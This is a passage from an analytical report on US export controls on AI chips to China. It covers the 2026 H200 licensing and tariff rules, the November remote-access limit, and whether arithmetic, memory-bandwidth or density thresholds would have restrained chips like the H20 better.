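The H200 is about 25% below both limits. The MI325X is 8% below the memory limit but only about 0.4% below the TPP limit. BIS did not explain either limit, but it named these two chips as examples of what the rule covers. Officials most likely set the TPP limit by rounding up the TPP of the faster of the two chips Trump had announced to the next thousand. If so, they based the limit on a sales decision already made rather than on an estimate of how much computing power would be dangerous.

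The H200's advantage over the H20 is mostly in arithmetic. It has 6.7 times the H20's TPP but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. On the 70-billion-parameter model used earlier, its maximum decode speed for one user is 69 tokens per second, against 57 for the H20. Its maximum prefill speed is the same as the H100's. Lewis describes the H200 as six times more powerful than the H20, which is about right for training and prefill but far too high for decode with few users.

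### Volume, testing and certification

To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to certify several things:

- **Volume:** The total TPP of the chips it sends to China is no more than half the total TPP of the same product that it has shipped to customers in the United States since launch.
- **Supply:** The exports will not delay US customers' orders for any of the company's advanced chips, or take foundry capacity from chips meant for US users.
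- **Use:** The chips are not for military or weapons purposes, and the buyer will screen anyone who uses them remotely. The exporter also gives BIS a list of intended remote users in China and several other countries.
- **Testing:** An independent laboratory will check every shipment in the United States before export. It can test a sample of the chips instead of each one.

The laboratory confirms the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. It must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. Testing gives BIS an independent check on figures it previously took from manufacturers' datasheets.

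The volume condition makes it much harder to sell China-specific chips. A B200 consists of two equal processor dies, so a version with one die and half the memory would have a TPP of 18,000 and memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, both below the limits. But shipments to China can be at most half of US shipments, so Nvidia could not export this chip without also selling it to American customers, who could buy the full B200 instead. BIS's summary of the rule also restricts the policy to chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026, although the regulation itself does not repeat that condition.

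The cap can rise over time because it is based on all US shipments since launch, but it will rise slowly if American customers move on to newer chips.

### How the government collects 25%

Because of the constitutional ban on export taxes, the government collects the fee as an import tariff. The President of the United States' *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a proclamation signed the day before the January rule took effect, sets a 25% tariff on chips in two narrow ranges:

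| TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | MI325X |

The proclamation does not name the chips, but the ranges fit them so closely that the match is almost certainly deliberate. This also supports the idea that officials based the January TPP limit on the MI325X.

To qualify for the milder review, Nvidia has to bring H200s from Taiwan to the United States for testing and pay the tariff before sending them to China. The proclamation rules out the refunds that importers can often claim when they re-export goods. Chips for large American data centers, research, startups and several other domestic uses are exempt, so the tariff applies mainly to chips headed abroad.

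Lewis calls this arrangement "ingenious, but legally dubious" and thinks someone may challenge it in court. She cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the fee would raise $6.5 billion, or 0.13% of US tax revenue. That implies about $26 billion in chip sales.

The H100 falls outside the tariff because its memory bandwidth, 3,350 GB/s, is too low. It is also below both January limits, so an exporter could apply to sell it without owing the tariff. According to Lewis, analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, thought the government would be more likely to approve the H200 and MI325X because it wanted the revenue.

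### Would H200 sales help or hurt the United States?

BIS argues that the conditions keep China's computing capabilities and supply from exceeding those of the United States. The volume cap gives this claim some support, because China can get at most one H200 for every two that American customers have bought. American companies can also buy Blackwell chips that China cannot. The administration's earlier argument that the H20 would compete with Huawei also applies to the H200.

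Critics are more concerned about the absolute number of chips. Lewis reports a CNAS estimate that the cap would allow about 900,000 H200-equivalents, including MI325Xs. CNAS also thought Nvidia might have sold about two million H200s in the United States, in which case the cap would allow a million H200s alone, so these estimates are approximate.

Together, 900,000 H200s have about as much processing power as six million H20s and about as much memory bandwidth as 1.1 million, which is close to the number of H20s that IFP thought China already had in April 2025. The sales would therefore add most to China's capacity for training and for serving many users at once.

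H200 exports at the full cap would also add far more computing power than Huawei could. CNAS averaged several forecasts and estimated that Huawei would produce 390,000 H200-equivalents in 2026, measured by TPP, so the full cap would more than triple the new supply. Lewis notes that OpenAI's entire deployed computing power in October 2025 was about 1.1 million H200-equivalents, only 22% more than the cap. Huawei did not plan to release a chip close to the H200 until the end of 2027.

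As with the H20, the argument about competing with Huawei is weak in the short term because the H200s would mostly add to China's supply of AI chips.

The limits are also hard to enforce. The laboratory can confirm what a chip does before it leaves the United States, but it cannot control who uses the chip in China. Lewis points out that BIS has no clear way to check whether Chinese buyers keep their promises or to punish them if they don't. BIS can refuse future licenses, but that would not bring back chips already delivered.

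The supply condition is also hard to meet if officials apply it strictly. Lewis reports that TSMC could meet only about a third of the demand for its most advanced manufacturing. New H200s for China would compete for some of that capacity. However, Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in January 2026, and selling those would require no new production.

Gibson Dunn, another law firm, questioned the requirement to screen remote users. It argued that making chip exports depend on who later uses cloud services "approaches the boundary of BIS's mandate". The government went further in that direction in November.

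### Sales to China by late 2026

The Chinese government was already blocking H200 imports "unless necessary" when Lewis wrote in February 2026. Some experts thought it was holding out for Blackwell chips, as it may have done when it discouraged purchases of the H20.

Nvidia appears to have delivered some H200s later. Kress said in November that the company was "no longer" shipping licensed Hopper products to China, which implied that it had shipped some before. These were probably H200s, because Nvidia had reported that it could not sell its H20 inventory. Nvidia's forecast included no Hopper sales to China, so the January cap was not limiting sales at the end of 2026.

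### The November 2026 limit on rented computing power

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them by renting time on chips in another country. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center could therefore generally let a Chinese company use chips that would have required a license to ship to that company.

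BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) began requiring exporters on November 19 to get a license if they know that chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A significant volume is more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. BIS reviews these license applications case by case.

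Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual scores. For H100s, the threshold works out to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758 chips

The threshold is 758 chips for both the H100 and the H200, because the measure excludes memory bandwidth. But 758 H200s can read data from memory 43% faster than 758 H100s, which makes them better for decode. The threshold is equivalent to about 333 B200s, fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

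A company below the threshold could still complete a training run the size of DeepSeek V3's, but it would take considerably longer. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s with an aggregate TPP of about 32 million, 2.7 times the limit. The training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, so 758 chips would need about 3,700 hours, or five months, if they ran as efficiently. The limit would be a much greater obstacle to a larger run, or to serving a popular model from one site.

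Morrison Foerster explains that the limit also applies across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as a single system, so a customer cannot avoid it just by spreading work over several connected buildings. Companies could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from separate data centers, though that would work better for serving a model than for training one.

The license requirement applies to the chips, not directly to the rental service. If a data center later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license even if they played no part in the original export. Data centers that already served such customers had 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers it contestable whether some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are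 right.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media or products in online stores, because it reasoned that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The same types of chips can run recommender systems and train language models, so BIS will need reliable information about how customers use the chips.

### Five more countries and fewer foundry options

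The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". US-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter meets the reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule came a week after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspected of passing on Nvidia chips.

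The rule also removes most of the ways a foundry could show that a chip from a designer linked to these five countries was not restricted. The Korean journalist 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that neither the foundry nor an approved packaging company can now clear these designers' chips by confirming a low transistor count. The same applies to designers from China, Russia and other countries in BIS's groups of concern, and to designers elsewhere whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these countries. These designers can now rely only on BIS approving or authorizing them.

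The change addresses a weakness in the transistor test. A Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Southeast Asia, divide an AI chip into parts with fewer than 30 billion transistors each, and order them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry. Some of the burden falls on small, legitimate designers in the five countries. 이 also expects the change to affect South Korea's chip industry, which has six of the 24 packaging companies that BIS originally approved.

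BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which is unusual for an export control. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the next day, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have given most countries outside a small group of allies a quota of 790 million TPP each for 2025 through 2027, enough for about 50,000 H100s. A buyer could also have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without using its country's quota.

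The repeal also ended the rule's controls on the weights of advanced AI models. BIS kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, and it kept a license exception for companies that manufacture such chips.

### Limits that Congress has considered

BIS can change all these numbers with another rule, but if they were in a statute, only Congress could change them. The GAIN AI Act, which Congress left out of its 2025 defense act, would have put the 2023 measures and the April 2025 letters' bandwidth limits into law. The H200's memory bandwidth is more than three times the bill's limit, so sellers would have had to offer the chip to American buyers first. BIS's January requirement to protect American customers' orders has a similar aim.

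The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress block individual licenses for advanced chips, much as it can block major arms sales. A separate bill, which the House passed on January 12, 2026, would expressly authorize BIS to regulate remote access, but it had not become law when Gibson Dunn reviewed the January rule. The lack of such a law may explain why BIS based its November controls on the export and transfer of chips, over which it already had authority, rather than on cloud services themselves.

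## Would different parameters have restrained these chips better?

A memory bandwidth limit in the 2023 rule would have stopped Nvidia from selling China a chip that beat the H100 at single-user decode, which no realistic arithmetic limit could have done. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would still have needed an arithmetic limit, because a chip with slower memory can be good at training and at processing prompts. The effect of each limit also changes as chips improve, and it changes faster for the arithmetic limit.

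### How much can a designer gain within the limits?

Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, searched for chip designs that complied with the limits on TPP, interconnect bandwidth and performance density but still ran language models quickly. Their optimized designs performed 4% better than a restricted baseline chip at prefill and 27% better at decode.

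The difference between the two figures makes sense because the rules limited arithmetic speed, which matters most for prefill, but not memory bandwidth, which matters most for decode. A compliant chip with a TPP just under 4,800 has less than a third of the H100's arithmetic speed, so the 4% gain does not mean that it can match an H100 at prefill.

Ning and Wentzlaff also tested how well a rule's measurements predict a chip's performance on language models. Chips with the same theoretical arithmetic speed can perform very differently. When they combined arithmetic speed with limits on a chip's architecture, the range of performance narrowed by a factor of 42.4 in the best case. Even with a measurement that predicts performance well, a regulator still has to decide where to set the limit.

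Nvidia's chips for China show the same problem on a smaller scale. The H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D both had to meet the 2023 arithmetic limits, but the H20's maximum single-user decode speed is almost three times that of the RTX Pro 6000D.

### How fast do the limited quantities grow?

Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted exponential trends to the published maximum speeds of 102 Nvidia data-center chips. Across all of them, 16-bit arithmetic speed grew by 62.3% a year and memory bandwidth by 22.6%. Among the best chips of each year, the rates were 68.7% and 29.6%. At these rates, memory bandwidth doubled every 3.4 years across all the chips and every 2.7 years among the best.

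The study does not estimate a growth rate for interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia's own specifications give a rough idea:

| | A100 (2020) | B300 (2025) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 4,992 | 56,000 | 11.2 times |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2,039 | 8,000 | 3.9 times |
| NVLink, both directions (GB/s) | 600 | 1,800 | 3 times |

Part of the growth in TPP comes from shorter number formats. The B300 reaches 4,500 TFLOPS at 8 bits, for a TPP of 36,000, and 14,000 TFLOPS at 4 bits, for a TPP of 56,000. BIS counts the highest value, so the B300's TPP overstates its advantage in work that needs 8 bits or more.

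Del Sozzo and colleagues used TPP to estimate how far the controls hold other countries back. They divided the B300's TPP by that of the best Nvidia chip they considered exportable under each set of rules. The B300's TPP was 23.6 times the H20's and 3.54 times the H200's. They also found a ratio of 3.54 under the 2022 rule, because the H800 had the same arithmetic speed as the H200.

The gap looks very different in other measures:

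| B300's advantage over | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 23.6 times | 3.54 times |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 15 times | 2.3 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| TPP per dollar | 5.16 times | 2.57 times |

The first and last rows are from the study, and the middle two follow from the published specifications. Allowing the H200 closed most of the arithmetic gap but hardly changed the gap in memory bandwidth, which was already small.

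These estimates assume that the controls work and that no company beyond their reach sells comparable chips. The second assumption is reasonable for now. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that the production capacity of Chinese companies such as Huawei was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% in 2027. But they doubt the gap will last, and point out that Britain's export restrictions on textile machinery did not stop the technology from reaching the United States and continental Europe.

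### How a fixed number ages

If a quantity doubles every *D* years, a chip that starts exactly at a threshold will have a successor 2^(*t*/*D*) times above it after *t* years. With the study's doubling times for all data-center chips, five years gives:

- Arithmetic: 2^(5/1.43) = 11.3 times the threshold
- Memory bandwidth: 2^(5/3.41) = 2.8 times the threshold

The arithmetic figure almost exactly matches the increase from the A100 to the B300. Memory bandwidth grew faster than its long-run trend over those years, so the bandwidth figure is probably too low for the best chips.

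An arithmetic limit therefore gets stricter relative to the best American chips even if BIS never changes it. This suits a government that wants as large a lead as possible, but ordinary products also reach the limit sooner. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, passed the A100's score two years after the A100 came out. CSET's *A Growing Yard* warned that the same thing was happening with CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers and servers. It suggested that BIS either had not meant to control CPUs or had not expected them to reach the thresholds for years.

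A limit on one quantity also lets a designer keep improving the others. Under the 2023 thresholds alone, Nvidia could have given the H20's successor 8,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, as much as the B300 has, without needing a license. That would have doubled the H20's maximum single-user decode speed on the 70-billion-parameter model to 114 tokens per second.

The January 2026 limits will also become outdated at different rates. If the H200 improved at the average rates, it would reach the TPP limit of 21,000 in about seven months and the memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 GB/s in about 18 months. To keep pace with new chips, BIS would have to raise the TPP limit by about 62% a year and the bandwidth limit by about 23%.

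*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) recommends that governments review controlled technologies periodically. It also warns that algorithms improve. A chip too slow to worry about today may be able to run a dangerous model later, so even a fixed gap in hardware does not guarantee a fixed gap in capability.

### Does the density test favor the wrong chips?

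Critics can argue that a limit on arithmetic per square millimeter favors large dies and old manufacturing processes, which is the opposite of good engineering. In *Designing Computer Systems under Sanctions and Sustainability*, Ning (2025) similarly called the rules counterintuitive to chip architects and argued that they make chips more expensive to manufacture.

The H20 shows how much silicon the test can waste. At the H100's performance density, a chip with the H20's TPP would need a die of 122 square millimeters. The H20's die is 814 square millimeters, or 6.7 times as large. A standard wafer holds roughly 500 of the smaller dies but only about 60 of the larger ones, even before allowing for defects.

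Defects normally make large dies even more expensive, but they add less to the cost here. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the full H100 die design has 18,432 processing cores, while the chips on sale use only 16,896 or 14,592, so Nvidia can switch off faulty ones. The H20 needs so little arithmetic performance that Nvidia could probably make it from dies too faulty for an H100.

BIS's defenders can reply that the expense is intentional, since a Chinese buyer who has to pay for more silicon and electricity gets less computing power. That is a good answer for a chip made with an old process, but a weaker one for the H20, which uses a modern process and has most of its arithmetic capacity disabled. Buyers outside China are affected too. Unless Nvidia used rejected dies, a million H20s took up factory capacity that could have produced about a million H100s for other customers.

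The density test also fails to distinguish the H20 from a much older chip. The V100, from 2017, has a TPP of 2,000 and a density of 2.5, not far below the H20's 2,368 and 2.9. But the V100's memory bandwidth is 900 GB/s, less than a quarter of the H20's. BIS had a good reason to test density, because otherwise a designer could divide a powerful chip into several smaller ones, but it was wrong to treat low density as a sign that a chip was old or weak in every respect.

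### Would more parameters catch gaming and scientific chips?

That depends on how BIS combines the parameters. Before the 2023 rule, CNAS's *America's Commercial Sanctions on China Could Get Much Worse* quoted the analyst Bill Drexel as saying that a limit on computing power alone would be simpler than looking for the right combination of computing power and interconnect bandwidth. The article warned that such a limit could also catch gaming chips. It did when BIS dropped the bandwidth condition, and officials had to add a test of whether a chip was "designed or marketed" for data centers.

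The table compares several chips against an arithmetic limit (the lowest TPP threshold from 2023), a memory limit (the bandwidth limit from Intel's notice) and a rule that requires a chip to reach both. The simulation chip is a hypothetical one that does 20 TFLOPS at 64 bits and has little hardware for shorter formats.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | TPP of 1,600 or more | Memory of 1,400 or more | Both |
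|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 2,039 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| L40S | 5,864 | 864 | Yes | No | No |
| V100 | 2,000 | 900 | Yes | No | No |
| RTX 4070 | 1,860 | 504 | Yes | No | No |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 1,008 | Yes | No | No |
| Simulation chip | 1,280 | 2,000 | No | Yes | No |

The arithmetic limit alone covers both gaming cards, and the memory limit alone covers the simulation chip. Restricting only chips that exceed both limits exempts all three and still covers the A800 and H20. It also exempts the L40S, a data-center chip with high arithmetic speed, so BIS would also have to keep its separate TPP limit of 4,800 for data-center chips.

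This division would not have lasted, because Nvidia's next top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has about 1,790 GB/s of memory bandwidth and would fail both tests. BIS would then have to raise the memory limit or exempt gaming cards again.

An exemption also has drawbacks. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* notes that some gaming cards suit demanding AI work and could substitute for data-center chips. Ning and Wentzlaff propose replacing the test of how a chip is marketed with limits on its architecture, which a laboratory can at least measure. These limits would allow cards that run games well but are inherently poor at AI.

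### Does every published number become a design target?

Nearly every threshold so far has led to chips designed to fit just within it. The A800 kept its links under the 2022 bandwidth limit, and Nvidia's three chips of late 2023 each came within 4% of a different threshold. Intel also adapted its chips to the limits, with a slower version of the Gaudi 2, mentioned in Tech Policy Press' *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls*, and later with the Gaudi 3. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that opposes broad controls, calls the policy largely a failure "since day one" and describes the later rules as attempts to plug loopholes.

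Keeping the limits private would not have solved the problem, because a company has to know a limit to comply with it and can then design a chip just below it. The government never published the limits in its April 2025 letters, yet the RTX Pro 6000D came within 0.1% of the reported memory limit.

If a limit covers everything that makes a chip dangerous, a chip designed to fall just below it is one the regulator decided to allow, so designing to a limit is not in itself a failure. The RTX Pro 6000D has about a third of the H20's memory bandwidth and no NVLink, and Chinese companies showed little interest in it. The A800 and H20 were more useful because BIS had left an important quantity unlimited or had limited one that mattered less than it expected.

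BIS was also slow to respond. Nvidia had samples of the H20 in November 2023, but the government did not restrict the chip until April 2025. About a million chips reached China in that time. IFP blamed the government for failing to adapt its controls even though it already had the legal authority to do so.

*Whack-a-Chip* (2024) argues that controls focused on hardware are futile, and urges the government to monitor Chinese developers' papers, code and models to track how efficiently they use the chips they have. Such monitoring would have helped BIS notice what DeepSeek could do with H800s. But it would not have established which chips need a license, so BIS would still have needed some threshold.

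### The case for a simple arithmetic limit

The main argument for regulating computing power, made by Sastry and colleagues, is that governments can easily measure, report and verify it. An exporter can usually calculate TPP from one line of a datasheet. Whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centers, or whether a package's "dominant function" is processing, is much more open to dispute.

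Even TPP is harder to apply correctly than it looks. A footnote in *Whack-a-Chip* correctly gives the RTX 4090 a score of 5,284.8 but labels the chip's 330.3 TFLOPS as MacTOPS. Entering that figure into BIS's formula as MacTOPS would double the score to about 10,570. CSET checked more than 900 products against the thresholds but still warned readers not to use its table as a compliance tool.

The other argument for an arithmetic limit is that it restrains both training and large-scale serving. The H20 was a poor chip for training, and in large-scale tests with DeepSeek's models it produced about a third as many tokens as the H100. But an arithmetic limit cannot do much about decode for a single user. To keep up with 4,000 GB/s of memory at 8 bits, a chip needs only two operations per byte:

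2 × 4,000 billion = 8 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 8 × 8 = 64

Recent phone processors score more than 64, and the lowest threshold in 3A090 is 25 times that figure. BIS could not have set an arithmetic limit low enough to slow the H20 at this task without also covering a huge number of ordinary products.

### The case for limiting bandwidth

A memory limit works where the arithmetic limit fails. These are the theoretical maximums for the 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, without the time spent reading each conversation's stored record:

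| Version of the H20 | One user (tokens per second) | Many users, total (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| As sold | 57 | 2,100 |
| TPP cut to 1,599 | 57 | 1,400 |
| Memory bandwidth cut to 1,398 GB/s | 20 | 2,100 |

Cutting a chip's arithmetic capacity reduces its total output but not its speed for one user. Cutting memory bandwidth slows the chip for each user, but doesn't reduce total output while conversations are short. Once conversations exceed about 4,400 tokens, the chip with slower memory takes longer to read each conversation's record than to do the arithmetic, so its total output falls too. Reasoning models often write that much, which makes a memory limit more valuable now than it would have been in 2022.

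Memory bandwidth also grows more slowly than arithmetic speed, so a limit on it needs adjusting less often. Bandwidth is about as easy to check as arithmetic speed, because a laboratory can measure it or an engineer can calculate it from the width and speed of the memory connection.

However, developers can get around a memory bandwidth limit by reading less data. If they store the same model at 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 35 GB, and the maximum speed on the RTX Pro 6000D doubles from 20 to 40 tokens per second. Buyers can also split a model across more chips. The April letters made this harder by limiting the sum of memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth, but the January 2026 rule does not limit that sum.

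A chip could avoid the memory limit altogether by using SRAM, fast memory built into the processor die, instead of HBM. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes one such chip, made by the American company Groq. Groq's chip has a few hundred megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of about 80,000 GB/s. BIS's January limit applies only to DRAM, so it would not cover this memory. SRAM even lowers a chip's performance density, because BIS includes the area of on-chip memory in the calculation.

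The drawback is low capacity. If each chip holds 250 MB, storing a 70 GB model takes 280 chips, and they need fast links to work together. A limit on interconnect bandwidth would therefore restrain this design better than a limit on DRAM. The DRAM limit is more useful for chips that use HBM, which include nearly all those Nvidia and AMD sell for large AI models.

The best test for the chips of 2023 would probably have combined the existing TPP limits with a memory limit for data-center chips above a TPP of 1,600. It would have covered the H20 without affecting the L20 or most gaming cards. BIS had less reason to see the need for a memory limit in 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

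### Did the 2023 rule replace redesign with smuggling?

Legal redesign and smuggling already existed together when the 2023 rule was released. A week after the release, CNAS (2023) wrote that smuggling should not come as a surprise, and reported that Chinese technology companies had recently ordered $5 billion of uncontrolled American chips while underground markets sold controlled ones. This is evidence against the more favorable view that the rule worked so well that Chinese companies had to turn from legal China-specific chips to smuggled ones.

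Later criminal cases support the same conclusion. *5G CATS* (2026) describes charges that US prosecutors brought in August 2025 against two people accused of sending Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. The alleged exports began in October 2022, a year before the rule. In October 2026, authorities arrested the owner of a California server business over more than $300 million of servers that allegedly took similar routes. The servers contained A100s, H100s and two types of gaming card.

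The H20 is the main evidence against the claim. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the ten weeks before the April 2025 letter, or about 383,000 chips at $12,000 each. *5G CATS* cites an estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations illegally in the three months to July 2025. If these were all H100s at $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, equal to about 220,000 H20s in arithmetic speed but only 28,000 in memory bandwidth.

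On these rough figures, smuggling was a serious source of training capacity but a minor source of memory bandwidth compared with legal H20 sales. This fits the chips' different strengths, since a company that wanted to train a large model had a reason to pay for smuggled H100s, while a company that wanted to serve one could buy H20s legally. The $1 billion estimate covers a period when the H20 itself was blocked, so it isn't evidence that smuggling had replaced redesign under the 2023 rule.

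Some accounts blur the distinction between legal and gray-market sales. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips reached China through "gray markets". But Nvidia designed those chips to be legal to sell, and the number is close to IFP's estimate for the H20 alone.

The controls may still have held China back overall. IFP estimated in 2025 that the United States had five times China's AI supercomputing capacity, and noted that Chinese companies repeatedly named a chip shortage as their main obstacle. These findings are evidence that the controls as a whole had an effect, though American companies' greater spending must account for some of the lead. They do not show that the 2023 thresholds were the right ones.

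Better parameters would not have stopped the smuggling. A stricter limit makes the banned chips more valuable. *5G CATS* points out that the controls apply to sales but include no check on where the chips end up. In the cases it describes, investigators had to reconstruct the routes from shipping and payment records months or years later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) similarly argues that, for the H200, auditing chips and users inside China matters more than formally strict limits.
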